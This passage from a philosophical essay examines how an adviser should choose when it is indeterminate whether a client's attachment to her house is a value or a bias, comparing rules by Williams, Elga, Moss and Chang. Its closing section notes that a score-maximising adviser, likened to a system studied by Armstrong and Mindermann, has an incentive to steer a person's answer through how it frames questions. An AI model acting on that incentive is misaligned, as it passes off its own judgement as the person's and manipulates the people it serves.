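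Maximality also gives some protection from neutral criticism. If the adviser lets the house, Mara's sister can say, without taking a side, that some other option would have been better for Mara. But she can't name keeping as the better option unless she thinks the reluctance is a value, or selling unless she thinks it is a bias. Caprice gives more protection, because a neutral critic can't even say that the person's choice wasn't best.

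It isn't obvious which kind of protection an adviser should want. In the flooded mine, anyone can tell the rescuer that blocking one of the shafts would have been better, and the rescuer can fairly reply that nobody could say which. The reply works because the rescuer lacked a fact. Mara's adviser lacked none, so a defender of Caprice will say that the adviser has no excuse for choosing an option they know to be second best. A defender of maximality can answer that the adviser had no better guidance than the rescuer, since the adviser couldn't determine which option to prefer even while knowing everything about Mara. This answer seems at least as good as the objection, because the rescuer is excused by having no information that favoured one shaft over the other, and the adviser had no information that favoured either of the two columns.

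Maximality permits too much. Without a coin to toss, the adviser may still let the house even when letting is worth only 1. Maximality also doesn't recommend a compromise when the compromise is excellent, since letting is only one of three permissible options even at a value of 9.9. Likewise, the doctor may give the cheap treatment or no treatment.

A principle that Williams mentions in a note would give a stronger result. According to *moral safety*, if it would be wrong to bring about an outcome, it is also wrong to risk it. One could extend this from risk to indeterminacy by requiring a person to do something that *determinately* avoids the outcome. If it would be wrong to leave Mara with an outcome worth 0, the adviser may neither keep nor sell the house, because for each option it is indeterminate whether it would do that. Letting the house determinately avoids that outcome, so the adviser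 must find a tenant.

This principle uses the facts that Caprice ignores and needs no credence or weight on either reading. But someone has to set the threshold below which an outcome is bad enough to count as wrong. If letting the house is worth 6, the adviser must let it when the threshold is 5, but all three options are wrong when it is 7. If no tenant is available, the adviser may neither keep the house nor sell it, so the principle helps Mara no more than telling her that it is indeterminate what to do.

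## Consistency over a series of choices

An adviser usually makes several decisions for a client. Mara's roof needs work, buyers come back, and last month's choice affects what is possible this month. An adviser who acts on a single credence, and changes it only when new evidence arrives, weighs the two readings of Mara's reluctance the same way in each choice until then. Without a single credence, an adviser often has several permissible options at each step. They can choose one today and a different one next month, and the combination can be bad for Mara on both readings.

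### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses this problem to argue that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. He imagines offering someone two bets, one right after the other, on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow".

| Choice | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −$10 | $15 |
| Bet B only | $15 | −$10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 |
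| Neither | $0 | $0 |

The person cares only about money, knows from the start that both offers are coming, and learns nothing about H in between. Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, whether or not H is true, so Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person will accept at least one. They don't have to accept both, because someone almost sure of H would prefer Bet B alone.

A person with a single credence p in H always accepts at least one of the two bets. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p to them, so they refuse it only if p is at least 0.6. Bet B is worth 25p − 10, so they refuse it only if p is at most 0.4.

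Now suppose the person's credences run from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is worth −$5 at 0.8, and Bet B is worth −$7.50 at 0.1. Under E-admissibility, they may refuse each bet when it is considered separately, so they may refuse both. Levi discussed a similar case and accepted this result, because he saw no obligation to use the same probabilities in both decisions. Elga's examples are about thin evidence, but the problem also arises for an adviser whose credal set contains only 0 and 1. That adviser may refuse Bet A using a credence of 1 and Bet B using a credence of 0.

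People still rely on the argument. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the paper's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gave it as a reason not to worry about DiGiovanni's conclusion that impartial altruism never favours one action over another.

Elga asks readers to imagine someone who refuses both bets and to agree that this person has been less than perfectly rational. He admits that he has no further argument for his main premise. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, thinks this is too little support for a claim that would rule out every theory of imprecise credence. He also objects that Elga evaluates each bet as if the other didn't exist. Someone who expects to accept Bet B after accepting Bet A should count accepting Bet A as worth a certain $5.

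In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that worst-case choice works with this kind of foresight. Suppose the person's credences run all the way from 0 to 1. If they have accepted Bet A, they will accept Bet B too, because taking both guarantees $5, while stopping at Bet A could lose them $10. If they have refused Bet A, they will refuse Bet B, whose worst result is a loss of $10. Looking ahead, they see that accepting Bet A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so they accept it. Elga points out another odd consequence of the rule, that people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

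Chandler also proposes a principle slightly weaker than Elga's. The most permissive rules for credal sets violate even this weaker principle, but at least one rule satisfies it.

### Paying for the house and then selling it

Foresight is less useful to an adviser who follows Caprice. Suppose no tenant is available and Mara's house is already under contract. The adviser can let the sale go through or cancel it for a fee that costs Mara 1 unit. If the adviser cancels, the buyer will return next month with the same offer.

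| Course of action | Value reading | Bias reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at once | 0 | 10 |
| Pay, then keep | 9 | −1 |
| Pay, then sell | −1 | 9 |

This month, paying the fee is better on the value reading, because the adviser can then keep the house. Next month, selling is better on the bias reading. If the adviser applies Caprice one step at a time, each choice is permissible, but together they leave Mara 1 unit worse off on both readings than if the adviser had sold at once.

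The adviser may foresee this and still be permitted to pay. If they expect to keep or sell with equal probability next month, paying is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1), or 4, on the value reading, and selling at once is worth 0. Paying becomes impermissible only if the adviser puts the chance of a later sale above 0.9. Worst-case choice does better here because the worst result after paying is −1, whatever the adviser does next month, while selling at once can't yield less than 0.

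Williams gives an example with the same structure. After Alpha has invested for Omega's benefit, the broker offers him half his money back to cancel the investment. If Alpha is not Omega, accepting gets him enough money for a mediocre party and loses him nothing. If he is Omega, he gives up riches for very little. Accepting leaves him with 5 in the first column of the original table and −95 in the second, whereas never investing would have given him 10 and −90. If Alpha makes each choice at random, independently and at even odds, he will invest and then cancel a quarter of the time, and Mara's adviser will make the equivalent losing choices just as often.

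Williams finds this awkward but not contradictory. It may be fine for someone to be in a relationship with either of two people but not with both. The buyback is strange because Alpha has already invested when he considers the offer, and the rule permits him to accept even when he takes the investment into account.

Supervaluation gives a better description of the adviser's error. The mistake was selling if Mara's reluctance is a value, and paying if it is a bias. So it is determinately true that the adviser made a mistake, but indeterminate which step it was. The same reasoning applies to Elga's bets, since at every credence from 0 to 1 at least one of the two refusals is a mistake. Someone could therefore agree with Elga that refusing both bets is irrational and still deny that the person has a precise credence. Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that treating imprecise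 credence as a kind of vagueness evades Elga's argument. But this doesn't help the adviser when the buyer returns, because it is still indeterminate whether to sell.

### Whole plans

One repair is to apply Caprice to whole courses of action, as Weatherson's version does. Paying and then keeping the house is best on the value reading, and selling at once is best on the bias reading. Paying and then selling is best on neither, so the rule forbids it.

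Elga objects to this kind of repair with an example about Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused Bet A and is now considering Bet B. In another, she is considering Bet B but was never offered Bet A. The consequences of accepting or refusing Bet B are the same in both, so Elga thinks the same choices must be rational in both. But if rationality applies to sequences of choices, Sally can rationally refuse Bet B only in the second situation.

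For the same comparison in Mara's case, suppose one adviser paid the cancellation fee, while another took over after Mara's sister had paid it. When the buyer returns, both advisers face the same choice. Keeping the house is worth 9 on the first reading and −1 on the second, and selling is worth −1 and 9. If plans matter, the first adviser isn't permitted to sell, but the second is. It is hard to explain to Mara why her interests should depend on who paid a fee last month.

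Elga rejects the view that a rational person needs a good reason to abandon a plan. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans about as plausible as one against breaking mirrors. He sees no reason for Sally to avoid breaking plans unless she dislikes doing so, which would change the example. He acknowledges that resolute choice theorists disagree, because people who stick to their plans sometimes satisfy their desires better overall. Their view seems more attractive when someone else bears the costs. For example, Mara has a legitimate complaint against an adviser who spent her money to save the house and then sold it on the same terms, even if the money is gone either way.

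Williams has a more practical worry. Judging a choice as part of a whole plan requires knowing the rest of the plan, including what the person would do in situations that may never arise. Only a "hyperplanner", who settles all of this in advance, could directly use a rule that judges choices this way. Telling the rest of us to choose a complete plan would be asking for something we almost certainly can't do.

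### Striking out sharpenings

Williams therefore looks for a rule that people can follow one choice at a time. He proposes a scoreboard that starts with every sharpening on it. Whenever a person does something that is permissible on only some sharpenings, they strike out the others. Later choices must be best on a sharpening that remains.

Mara's adviser pays the fee, which rules out the sharpening on which her reluctance is a bias. When the buyer returns, only the sharpening on which it is a value remains, so the adviser keeps the house.

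The same method works with Randomize. Suppose a person will receive two offers, and accepting both would mean a certain loss. No sharpening favours accepting both, 30% favour accepting only the first, 20% favour accepting only the second, and 50% favour accepting neither. The person therefore has a 30% chance of accepting the first offer and a 70% chance of refusing it.

If they accept the first offer, every remaining sharpening favours refusing the second, so they are certain to refuse it. If they refuse the first, the remaining weights are 0.2 for accepting the second and 0.5 for refusing it, so they accept it with a chance of 0.2/0.7, or 2/7. Their overall chance of accepting only the second is 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2, as the original weights required, and they never accept both. If they had made the two choices independently using the original chances, they would have accepted both 6 per cent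 of the time.

Williams checks this model against how people classify colours. Suppose someone goes through 99 borderline patches, starting at the red end, and says whether each is red. There are 100 places to draw the line. After calling the first 90 patches red, they have struck out 90 of these places, and the next patch is red on 9 of the remaining 10. So they will probably call it red too, though it is quite orange and they would probably have said "not red" if it had come first. This fits the pressure people feel to keep giving the same answer. Williams admits that the model fits less well with what people do after they switch to "not red". They tend to go back and change their last few answers, but the scoreboard never restores a struck-out sharpening.

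The order of decisions would also matter for Mara. Suppose an adviser works through a long series of her attachments, from the clearest values to the clearest biases, each a little more doubtful as a value than the last. After treating most of the earlier ones as values, the adviser will probably treat the next as a value too. An adviser who started from the other end would probably treat that same attachment as a bias. The scoreboard keeps each adviser consistent, but whether Mara keeps or loses an attachment may depend on which one came up first.

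### Making up one's mind

The scoreboard may be just a record of what the adviser has done. Alternatively, the adviser may come to believe one of the readings, as in mind-making. Paying the fee would then involve deciding that Mara's reluctance is a value, and the adviser would keep the house next month because of that belief.

Elga criticizes a similar proposal, on which acting narrows a person's credences. Suppose someone with a wide range of credences about rain may wear either an uncomfortable poncho or a suede jacket. The proposal implies that putting on the poncho should make them confident that it will rain, and putting on the jacket, that it won't. But their choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

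Williams replies that an act can provide evidence if the person acting assumes that they act rationally. The adviser knows that they paid the fee. If they are rational, paying must have been rational, and it was rational only if Mara's reluctance is a value. So they rule out the bias reading.

This seems like the wrong way to learn about Mara. The adviser chose to pay for no reason, and now draws a conclusion about her by assuming the choice was rational. Mind-making is less dangerous here than in the rain example, where the conclusion might also be false, because there is no hidden fact about Mara for the adviser to get wrong. But if Mara's sister asks how the adviser knows that the house matters to Mara, "I paid the fee" is still a poor answer. The adviser doesn't need to give that answer if the scoreboard is just a record.

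### Answering only for the present choice

Moss denies that rationality requires consistency with one's past choices. On her view, known as time-slice rationality, what a person may rationally do at a given time depends on their state of mind then. Past choices matter only if they affect what the person now believes or wants, or what their options will lead to. An adviser who pays the fee and later sells may therefore have acted rationally both times.

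As Lennertz (2022) explains, Moss suggests that a person with imprecise credences can identify with one precise credence when they act. She compares this to a moral dilemma, which makes it easier to accept. Someone torn between staying with a sick parent and taking a job abroad might turn the job down in March and accept it in June. They may have changed their mind about which matters more, and we wouldn't necessarily call either decision irrational, even if the delay left them worse off.

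This view makes the two advisers simple to compare. Both face the same options when the buyer returns, so if they are in the same state of mind, the same choices are permissible for both. The view also fits the common advice to ignore sunk costs.

Moss's answer is less satisfying when the person could foresee the whole series of choices. If a hundred advisers each have a client like Mara, and each chooses at random both times, about 25 of the clients will pay a fee to cancel a sale that goes through a month later. Moss can say that none of these advisers was irrational at any moment. The clients might accept that and still want advisers who follow a different rule.

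In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) take a middle position. They argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them.

### A reward for waiting

Elga raised a further problem in response to an early version of Williams's paper. Suppose Alpha can invest now, reject the offer now, or take a few extra dollars, worth 1 unit, and decide in five minutes whether to invest. Waiting seems obviously right, because he will still have both options and be slightly richer.

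But Alpha knows that he follows Randomize, so he expects that if he waits, he will invest or reject with equal probability. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, which is less than the 100 from investing now. If he isn't Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, which is less than the −90 from rejecting now. Waiting isn't best on either sharpening, so Caprice forbids it.

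Now suppose the buyer will give Mara something worth 1 unit if her adviser takes a week to decide.

| Option | Value reading | Bias reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keep now | 10 | 0 |
| Sell now | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, then choose at random | 6 | 6 |
| Wait, then keep | 11 | 1 |
| Wait, then sell | 1 | 11 |

Waiting has an expected value of 6 on both readings, like letting the house in the original table, and Caprice forbids it for the same reason. Yet whichever option the adviser picks, Mara would be 1 unit better off if the adviser had waited first. Williams finds it unacceptable to forbid waiting, and offers four answers.

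The first answer is that the adviser can decide now what to do next week. "Wait, then keep" and "wait, then sell" are each best on one reading, so the adviser may choose either. Williams likes this answer but doesn't think it goes far enough. The reward for waiting might instead be a small chance of a much better offer that depends on something as remote as a vote at the United Nations, and people don't usually make plans for events like that.

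His second answer is to let each sharpening support a complete plan, even though the adviser never works one out. The adviser only has to make each choice fit at least one plan still on the scoreboard, and every such plan begins with waiting. The drawback is that people usually explain their choices by what they now believe and want and the options in front of them, and this answer departs from that practice. That ordinary reasoning led to the conclusion that Alpha shouldn't wait.

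The third answer is to calculate the value of waiting differently, assuming on each sharpening that the person will later do what that sharpening recommends. Waiting is then worth 101 and −89 to Alpha on the two readings and 11 to Mara on both, which makes it the best option. Williams accepts that this assumption looks ad hoc but defends it as a shortcut that gives the same results as the second answer.

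Mind-making provides the fourth answer, which gives the same numbers but bases them on the adviser's beliefs. Suppose the adviser is sure of acting rationally next week. On the value reading, that will mean keeping the house, so the adviser is sure of keeping it, and on the bias reading the adviser is equally sure of selling it.

But the adviser also knows that each outcome has a chance of 0.5, and a person's credence in an outcome should usually match its known chance. Williams points out that David Lewis allowed exceptions for people who have further information about the outcome, such as a reliable report from the future. The adviser, however, has only an assumption about their own rationality, and knows that they will make the choice for no reason. The second answer seems safer because it lets the adviser wait without being certain of something that has an even chance of not happening.

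### Choosing at random and tossing a coin

If the adviser could instead earn the extra unit by tossing a fair coin to choose today, the toss would be worth 6 on both readings. The adviser would have no later choice to plan or make assumptions about, so none of Williams's four answers changes this figure. The toss is still not the best option on either reading, so Caprice still forbids it.

Waiting and tossing the coin each give Mara an even chance of keeping the house and an even chance of selling it, and both come with the same reward. Still, Williams's theory makes waiting better on both readings, by 11 to 6. He calls this preference for making the choice oneself "intriguing and puzzling", but knows of no argument that it is wrong.

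He offers one reason to think that the difference between choosing at random and tossing a coin matters. If Alpha himself chooses at random to invest, he rules out the sharpening on which he isn't Omega, so he will turn down the buyback. If a coin makes him invest, he has ruled out neither sharpening, and nothing on the scoreboard stops him from accepting the buyback and losing 5 units on either one.

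But Mara's adviser could get the same protection by resolving to follow through on the coin's result. If it lands on "keep", they treat her reluctance as a value from then on, as if they had made up their mind. Tossing the coin would then lead to the same immediate outcomes and later choices as deciding. Williams's reason also gives no grounds for preferring either method when no further decisions will depend on the result.

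The prohibition can also deprive Mara of up to 5 units. With a reward of r units, the coin is worth 5 + r on both readings, and Caprice forbids it as long as r is below 5. So an adviser who is about to choose at random anyway must turn down the reward just because it involves tossing a coin. If the adviser owes Mara a real decision, that might justify a small sacrifice, but picking arbitrarily doesn't seem to show her much more respect than tossing a coin.

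### What a fixed weight achieves

The hedging policy avoids all these problems as long as the adviser keeps the same credence, w, throughout. If one plan is better than another on both readings, its expected value is higher for every w from 0 to 1, so an adviser who compares whole plans never chooses the worse one. Comparing options one step at a time gives the same result, because an adviser who keeps the same w will later want to carry out the rest of the best plan.

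In the example with the cancellation fee, paying and then keeping the house is worth 10w − 1, and selling at once is worth 10(1 − w). The adviser pays only if w is at least 0.55. When the buyer returns, the adviser sells only if w is at most 0.5, so an adviser with a fixed w never pays and then sells. At w = 0.5, waiting a week and tossing the coin are both worth 6, while keeping or selling now is worth 5. The hedging policy therefore treats waiting and tossing the coin the same way when they have the same outcomes.

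The adviser could get these benefits without believing anything to degree w. They could use w as a standing policy for making choices while suspending judgement about Mara.

Lennertz doubts that the weight can be separated so easily from belief. If someone must always act on one particular credence function, he asks, in what sense is it not their precise credence? The question has force for a functionalist, but anyone who thinks a credence must do more than guide choice can reply that the weight falls short of one, however faithfully the adviser uses it.

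Elga has a different objection to combining imprecise beliefs with precise choices. He considers the *midpoint rule*, under which people value a bet using the midpoint of their range of credences. If the range runs from 0.1 to 0.8, they should pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. But if the evidence is too thin to determine an exact credence, Elga thinks it would be just as strange for it to determine an exact price. For Mara's adviser, the midpoint rule amounts to hedging at even odds, as Vinding's graded measure did.

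In the errata, Elga credits Moss with showing that people who follow the midpoint rule don't always act like people with precise credences. For example, suppose Mara's reluctance could be a value, a bias or a habit, and the adviser's credal set contains three functions, each certain of a different reading. The range for each reading runs from 0 to 1, so each midpoint is 0.5, and the three midpoints add up to 1.5. An adviser who valued three £1 tickets separately, one for each reading, would pay 49p for each. They would spend £1.47 and win exactly £1. So weights protect the adviser from certain losses only if they obey the rules of probability.

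Consistency also requires the adviser to use the same weight for drives that are alike in every relevant way. Suppose Mara is attached to her mother's piano in the same way as to the house, and that for each object, keeping it is worth 10 on the value reading and selling it is worth 10 on the bias reading. An adviser who gives the value reading a weight of 0.7 for the house and 0.3 for the piano will give up 1 unit to keep the house and will sell the piano. Together these choices are worth 9 on each reading, whereas selling the house and keeping the piano would have been worth 10 on each.

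But consistency doesn't settle which weight the adviser should use. Fixed weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are equally consistent, and in the original table they lead the adviser to sell, let and keep the house, respectively. Elga deliberately leaves this open, saying that several precise credences may be rational on the same evidence. Even extreme weights are nearly as good. An adviser with a weight of 1 never chooses a plan that is worse on both readings, though they may choose one that is worse only on the bias reading. A weight of 1 also leads to the same choices as deciding that Mara's reluctance is a value, so the argument from consistency supports mind-making about as well as it supports hedging.

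The argument also depends on the weight staying fixed. An adviser who used 0.6 this month and 0.4 next month would pay the fee and then sell the house. Someone whose weight is an ordinary credence keeps it fixed because their evidence hasn't changed. If the weight doesn't represent a belief, the adviser has only a resolution to keep using it, and Elga's question to Sally applies here too. Why should a policy adopted last month constrain a choice that is otherwise the same? If a resolution can constrain that choice, the adviser could instead resolve never to complete a plan that is worse on both readings than another that was available. That would prevent the loss without giving either reading a weight.

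A weight may still be more convenient. Williams reports a suggestion from Caie that a person could keep track of a complete plan by adopting the precise beliefs and values that would justify it. An adviser who has to manage Mara's affairs for twenty years can't list every combination of choices to avoid, but can easily remember 0.5. That is a reason to record a weight in her file and keep it fixed, but not a reason to choose 0.5 over 0.3, which is just as easy to remember.

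## Cases that mix uncertainty with indeterminacy

An adviser is rarely certain that no fact settles whether a drive is a value or a bias. Mara may have told her sister something that settles the question, or nothing may settle it, and her adviser may not know which. Williams limits his rule for indeterminate choices to people who have no ordinary uncertainty, and says that a theory covering both is still needed.

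Williams's method for constructing credal sets already covers such cases. On each sharpening, a person's credence in a vague claim is their total credence in the situations where that sharpening makes the claim true. Suppose Alpha is 0.5 confident that he will enter the Cabinet and 0.5 confident that the whole business is a bad dream, in which case he will certainly survive. His credence that he will be around tomorrow evening is 1 on the sharpening where Alpha is Omega, and 0.5 on the sharpening where he isn't.

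Williams doesn't work out whether this Alpha should accept the broker's offer. But if the investment pays whoever is there tomorrow, investing is better at any credence in survival above 0.1, so it is best on both sharpenings and Caprice requires it. Alpha no longer has a dilemma, although it is still indeterminate whether he would survive the machine.

### Three possibilities for Mara

Suppose Mara's adviser has a credence of 0.5 that her reluctance is determinately a value, 0.2 that it is determinately a bias, and 0.3 that it is indeterminate. The credence in the value reading is then 0.8 on the sharpening that counts the indeterminate case as a value, and 0.5 on the one that counts it as a bias. Williams doesn't apply his method to a mixed case with a middle option, but applying it here gives the first two rows below. The third row counts an indeterminate reluctance as half a value, as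 a theory of degrees of truth might, and the last uses the worse of the two results, as the Choquet expectation does.

| Treatment of the indeterminate case | Keep | Sell | Let it out | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a value | 8 | 2 | 6 | Keep |
| As a bias | 5 | 5 | 6 | Let |
| As half a value | 6.5 | 3.5 | 6 | Keep |
| By the worse result | 5 | 2 | 6 | Let |

Caprice permits any option that is best on at least one sharpening, so the adviser may keep the house or let it. Letting it is second best in every situation the adviser thinks possible. But on the second sharpening, the adviser is at even odds about an ordinary fact, and letting the house protects against being wrong about it.

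The example also shows why the limit on Williams's other rule matters. That rule permits an option unless it is determinately impermissible given all the facts. Letting would not be the best option under any set of facts about Mara, so without the limit the rule would forbid it even to an adviser whose doubts were entirely ordinary.

Worst-case choice and minimax regret now disagree, although both selected letting in Mara's original table. If the credal set contains only 0.5 and 0.8, the worst expected values are 5 for keeping and 6 for letting, so worst-case choice selects letting. But keeping falls short of the best option by at most 1, while letting can fall short by 2, so minimax regret selects keeping. None of the rules selects selling, so an adviser who can't decide which rule to use can still turn the buyer away.

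It also makes sense to investigate again. Suppose a call to Mara's sister would reveal which of the three possibilities is actual. The adviser would then get 10 in the two determinate cases, and an average of 5 in the indeterminate case by randomly choosing whether to keep or sell. The expected value with the call is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5, or 8.5, on either sharpening. Without the call, the best option is worth 8 on one sharpening and 6 on the other.

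### How much ordinary doubt is enough

Caprice permits letting at 6 if and only if the credence in the value reading is between 0.4 and 0.6 on at least one sharpening. Williams doesn't state this condition, but it follows from his rule and Mara's table. In a simpler test that gives the same result, the adviser may let the house only if their credence that the reluctance is determinately a value, or their credence that it is determinately a bias, lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

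| Determinately a value | Determinately a bias | Indeterminate | Credence in the value reading | Caprice permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 or 0.7 | Keep |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 or 0.5 | Keep or let |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.55 or 0.45 | Let |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.65 or 0.35 | Keep or sell |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 or 0 | Keep or sell |

An adviser who is more than 0.6 confident that there is no answer cannot meet the condition. The limit is much lower for an adviser who finds the two determinate answers equally likely. Caprice requires this adviser to let the house at a credence of 0.19 in indeterminacy, because letting is best on both sharpenings, but forbids it at 0.21, even though letting is then only 0.05 short of the best option. It seems implausible that such a small change of opinion about a philosophical question should matter so much to Mara's tenant.

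The better a compromise is, the more an adviser can doubt that there is an answer and still choose it. If letting the house were worth 9, the even-handed adviser could choose to let it until their credence in indeterminacy passed 0.8.

The doctor with the borderline patient is in a similar position. With the benefits and costs assumed earlier, the cheap treatment is best whenever the doctor's credence that the patient is alive is between about 0.07 and 0.83. If the doctor is 0.6 confident that the case is borderline and 0.2 confident of each determinate answer, that credence is 0.8 on one sharpening and 0.2 on the other, so the cheap treatment is best on both. Williams's conclusion that indeterminacy does not tolerate compromise holds for a doctor who is nearly certain that the case is borderline, but Caprice requires this less certain doctor to compromise by giving the cheap treatment.

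So far the adviser's credences about the facts have been exact. When they aren't, a sharpening may not recommend a single option. Williams suggests in a note that one could first apply a rule for ordinary uncertainty, perhaps Levi's, within each sharpening, and then treat the result as that sharpening's recommendation. Suppose the adviser is still 0.3 confident that there is no answer, but can say only that the credence in a determinate value is between 0.35 and 0.5. On the first sharpening, the credence in the value reading runs from 0.65 to 0.8, and Levi's rule recommends keeping. On the second, it runs from 0.35 to 0.5, and the rule recommends letting, so the adviser still has to choose between the two.

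### A coin that lands hails

An adviser who is certain of indeterminacy can still have an exact middling credence, as an example from Williams shows. Suppose nothing settles whether the invented word "hails" means heads or tails, and someone is about to toss a fair coin. However the coin lands, it will be indeterminate whether it landed hails. But "hails" means heads on one sharpening and tails on the other, and heads and tails each have a chance of 0.5. The right credence in "the coin will land hails" is therefore exactly 0.5 on both sharpenings.

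So we can have a precise credence in a claim even when it is indeterminate. We need a set of credences only when the claim's probability differs between sharpenings. Mara's adviser had credences of 1 and 0 because the adviser knew all the facts, and those facts made the claim true on some sharpenings and false on others.

The coin example also shows that Williams would have to reject one assumption in the proof that credence in a claim known to be indeterminate must be 0, namely that anyone certain of a claim is certain that it is determinate. On the sharpening where "hails" means heads, a person who supposes that the coin lands hails becomes certain that it does, while still knowing that it is indeterminate whether it does.

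A somewhat contrived version of Mara's case has this structure. Suppose her reluctance is entirely about her mother or entirely about the building, and the adviser is at even odds about which. Suppose also that "value" has two admissible sharpenings. One counts attachments to people as values and attachments to buildings as biases, and the other does the reverse. The adviser knows that it is indeterminate whether her reluctance is a value, but has a credence of 0.5 in the value reading on both sharpenings. If nothing more can be learned before the decision, letting is worth 6 and the other options 5, so Caprice requires the adviser to let the house.

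Suppose Mara's sister rings to say that Mara's attachment was always about their mother. The adviser's credence becomes 1 on one sharpening and 0 on the other, and Caprice forbids letting. The adviser has learned more about Mara and lost the justification for hedging. If the adviser could have rung the sister first, letting would have been impermissible all along, because a plan to find out what the attachment is about and then follow one of the two definitions is worth 10 on the sharpening that uses that definition.

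Williams's example therefore supports the 0.5 only for an adviser who doesn't know some relevant fact. The number measures uncertainty about a coin, or about what Mara is attached to, and the indeterminacy of "hails" or "value" doesn't change it in these cases. The example gives no reason to hedge to an adviser who knows everything about Mara.

### Leaving Mara room to decide

An adviser may have a reason to find a tenant that doesn't require a credence in either reading, because Mara may settle the question herself. She might spend a summer in the house and decide that she is someone who keeps it, or that she has been putting off a sale for no good reason. If the adviser has already sold the house, she has nothing left to decide.

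Suppose she will make up her mind within a year, and that this year accounts for a tenth of what is at stake. Also suppose that her answer determines how well each option served her over the whole period, and that the adviser will follow her answer if she still owns the house.

| Option | She settles on value | She settles on bias |
|---|---|---|
| Keep for a year, then follow her answer | 10 | 9 |
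| Let for a year, then follow her answer | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Sell now | 0 | 10 |

The columns now concern what Mara will decide, an ordinary fact about the future. The adviser can look for evidence about it, bet on it and eventually find out, so a credence in it can serve every purpose that a credence in the value reading couldn't. If q is the credence that she will settle on value, keeping is worth 9 + q, letting is worth 9.6 and selling is worth 10(1 − q). Letting is best when q is between 0.04 and 0.6. When q is 0.5, letting is best on both sharpenings of her present reluctance, so even Caprice requires it.

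Most of the benefit comes from not selling, though. At even odds, letting the house is worth 9.6 and keeping it empty is worth 9.5, so an adviser who dislikes dealing with tenants loses very little by leaving it empty. The reasoning also requires that Mara can end the lease and that there is a real prospect of her deciding. If she never decides, a series of one-year leases amounts to the old compromise.

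An adviser who relies on a person's past behaviour may prevent her from deciding. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system which learns only from a person's past preferences gives no weight to the person they may become. The paper draws on L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change what a person values in ways that outsiders can't foresee, and warns that an assistant may keep people from such experiences by holding them to their present values. In its model, stronger anchoring to past preferences lowered the population's welfare, though fast updating could offset part of the harm.

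Mara has refused every offer so far, so a system trained on her record would probably keep the house. She might learn more about her attachment from a year with strangers living there, though keeping the house looks cautious. Renting it out could leave her more room to decide than keeping it, for reasons the table omits.

### Whether the adviser may settle it for her

Perhaps the adviser doesn't need to wait. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that when a vague concept leaves it indeterminate which option to choose, a person may arbitrarily make the concept precise enough to settle the choice, and a machine may toss a coin. She contrasts this with hard choices between options that are on a par, a relation that never permits a coin toss. Mara's drive is indeterminate by assumption, so Chang's view seems to let the adviser define "value" in a way that decides what happens to the house.

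Chang's permission covers only reasons that come from how the options relate to one another. It leaves room for other reasons against tossing the coin, such as the fact that the house belongs to Mara. The permission also needs care in mixed cases, because a third option can be better than the toss. With credences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a coin toss between keeping and selling is worth 5 on both sharpenings, and letting is worth 6, so the adviser should not toss the coin, whoever owns the house.

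Mind-making would let the adviser settle the question by a groundless judgement. When Alpha makes such a judgement about his own future, its immunity from neutral criticism is a good defence. But Mara's sister can tell the adviser, "That was for Mara to decide." Her complaint is true, if at all, on both sharpenings, and she can make it without taking a view on whether the reluctance is a value.

Mind-making also commits the adviser to treating Mara's similar attachments alike, but Mara has made no such commitment. If she later decides that the piano can go, it would be absurd for the adviser to refuse because of a judgement that the adviser made without grounds.

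Mara can change this by giving the adviser authority. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, argues that people can sometimes resolve moral indeterminacy by taking on obligations or waiving claims against others. They can do this by explicit agreement or by implicitly endorsing a social convention, though he thinks both have important limits. Mara could promise not to complain about the result and tell the adviser to use their own judgement. Or both could rely on a convention that advisers don't sell a family home without the owner's clear consent.

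A waiver removes Mara's complaint against the adviser, but it doesn't seem to make either reading true. If she says "do what you like with it", she lets the adviser decide but leaves open whether the house matters to her. That may be enough for the adviser to act, and it gives the adviser an explanation to offer Mara's sister, which the 0.5 did not.

In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview, Chang says that designers should teach AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who can then settle them by commitment. She means choices between options that are on a par, which she denies are indeterminate. But the practice suits Mara's case at least as well, because asking her respects her authority whether the case involves parity or indeterminacy. A system could tell her that it has found nothing more to learn about her reluctance and ask what she wants the reluctance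 to count for.

### Influencing her answer

Mara's answer may depend on how the adviser asks. In 1950, only 36 per cent of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be allowed to report freely from the United States when pollsters asked that question first. The figure was 73 per cent when pollsters first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union. If Mara's reluctance is indeterminate, she may be just as easy to lead. She could tell an adviser who starts with her mother's last years that she wants to keep the house, and tell one who starts with the roof that she wants to sell.

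This gives an adviser who maximises her eventual score a reason to steer her. Suppose the buyer raises the offer, so that selling is worth 12 if she settles on bias and keeping is still worth 10 if she settles on value. The adviser then does better by talking about the roof. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar incentive in a system that gave a small credence to a goal it could induce. Here the adviser can have the incentive without being wrong about what Mara wanted, because there was no fact about it.

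Mara's answer was supposed to give the adviser authority to act. If the adviser chose the answer by choosing the questions, it is the adviser's own judgement presented as Mara's, and her sister's complaint applies again. This is so even if Mara was not harmed, since she ends up with 12 instead of 10 and no value of hers was overridden.

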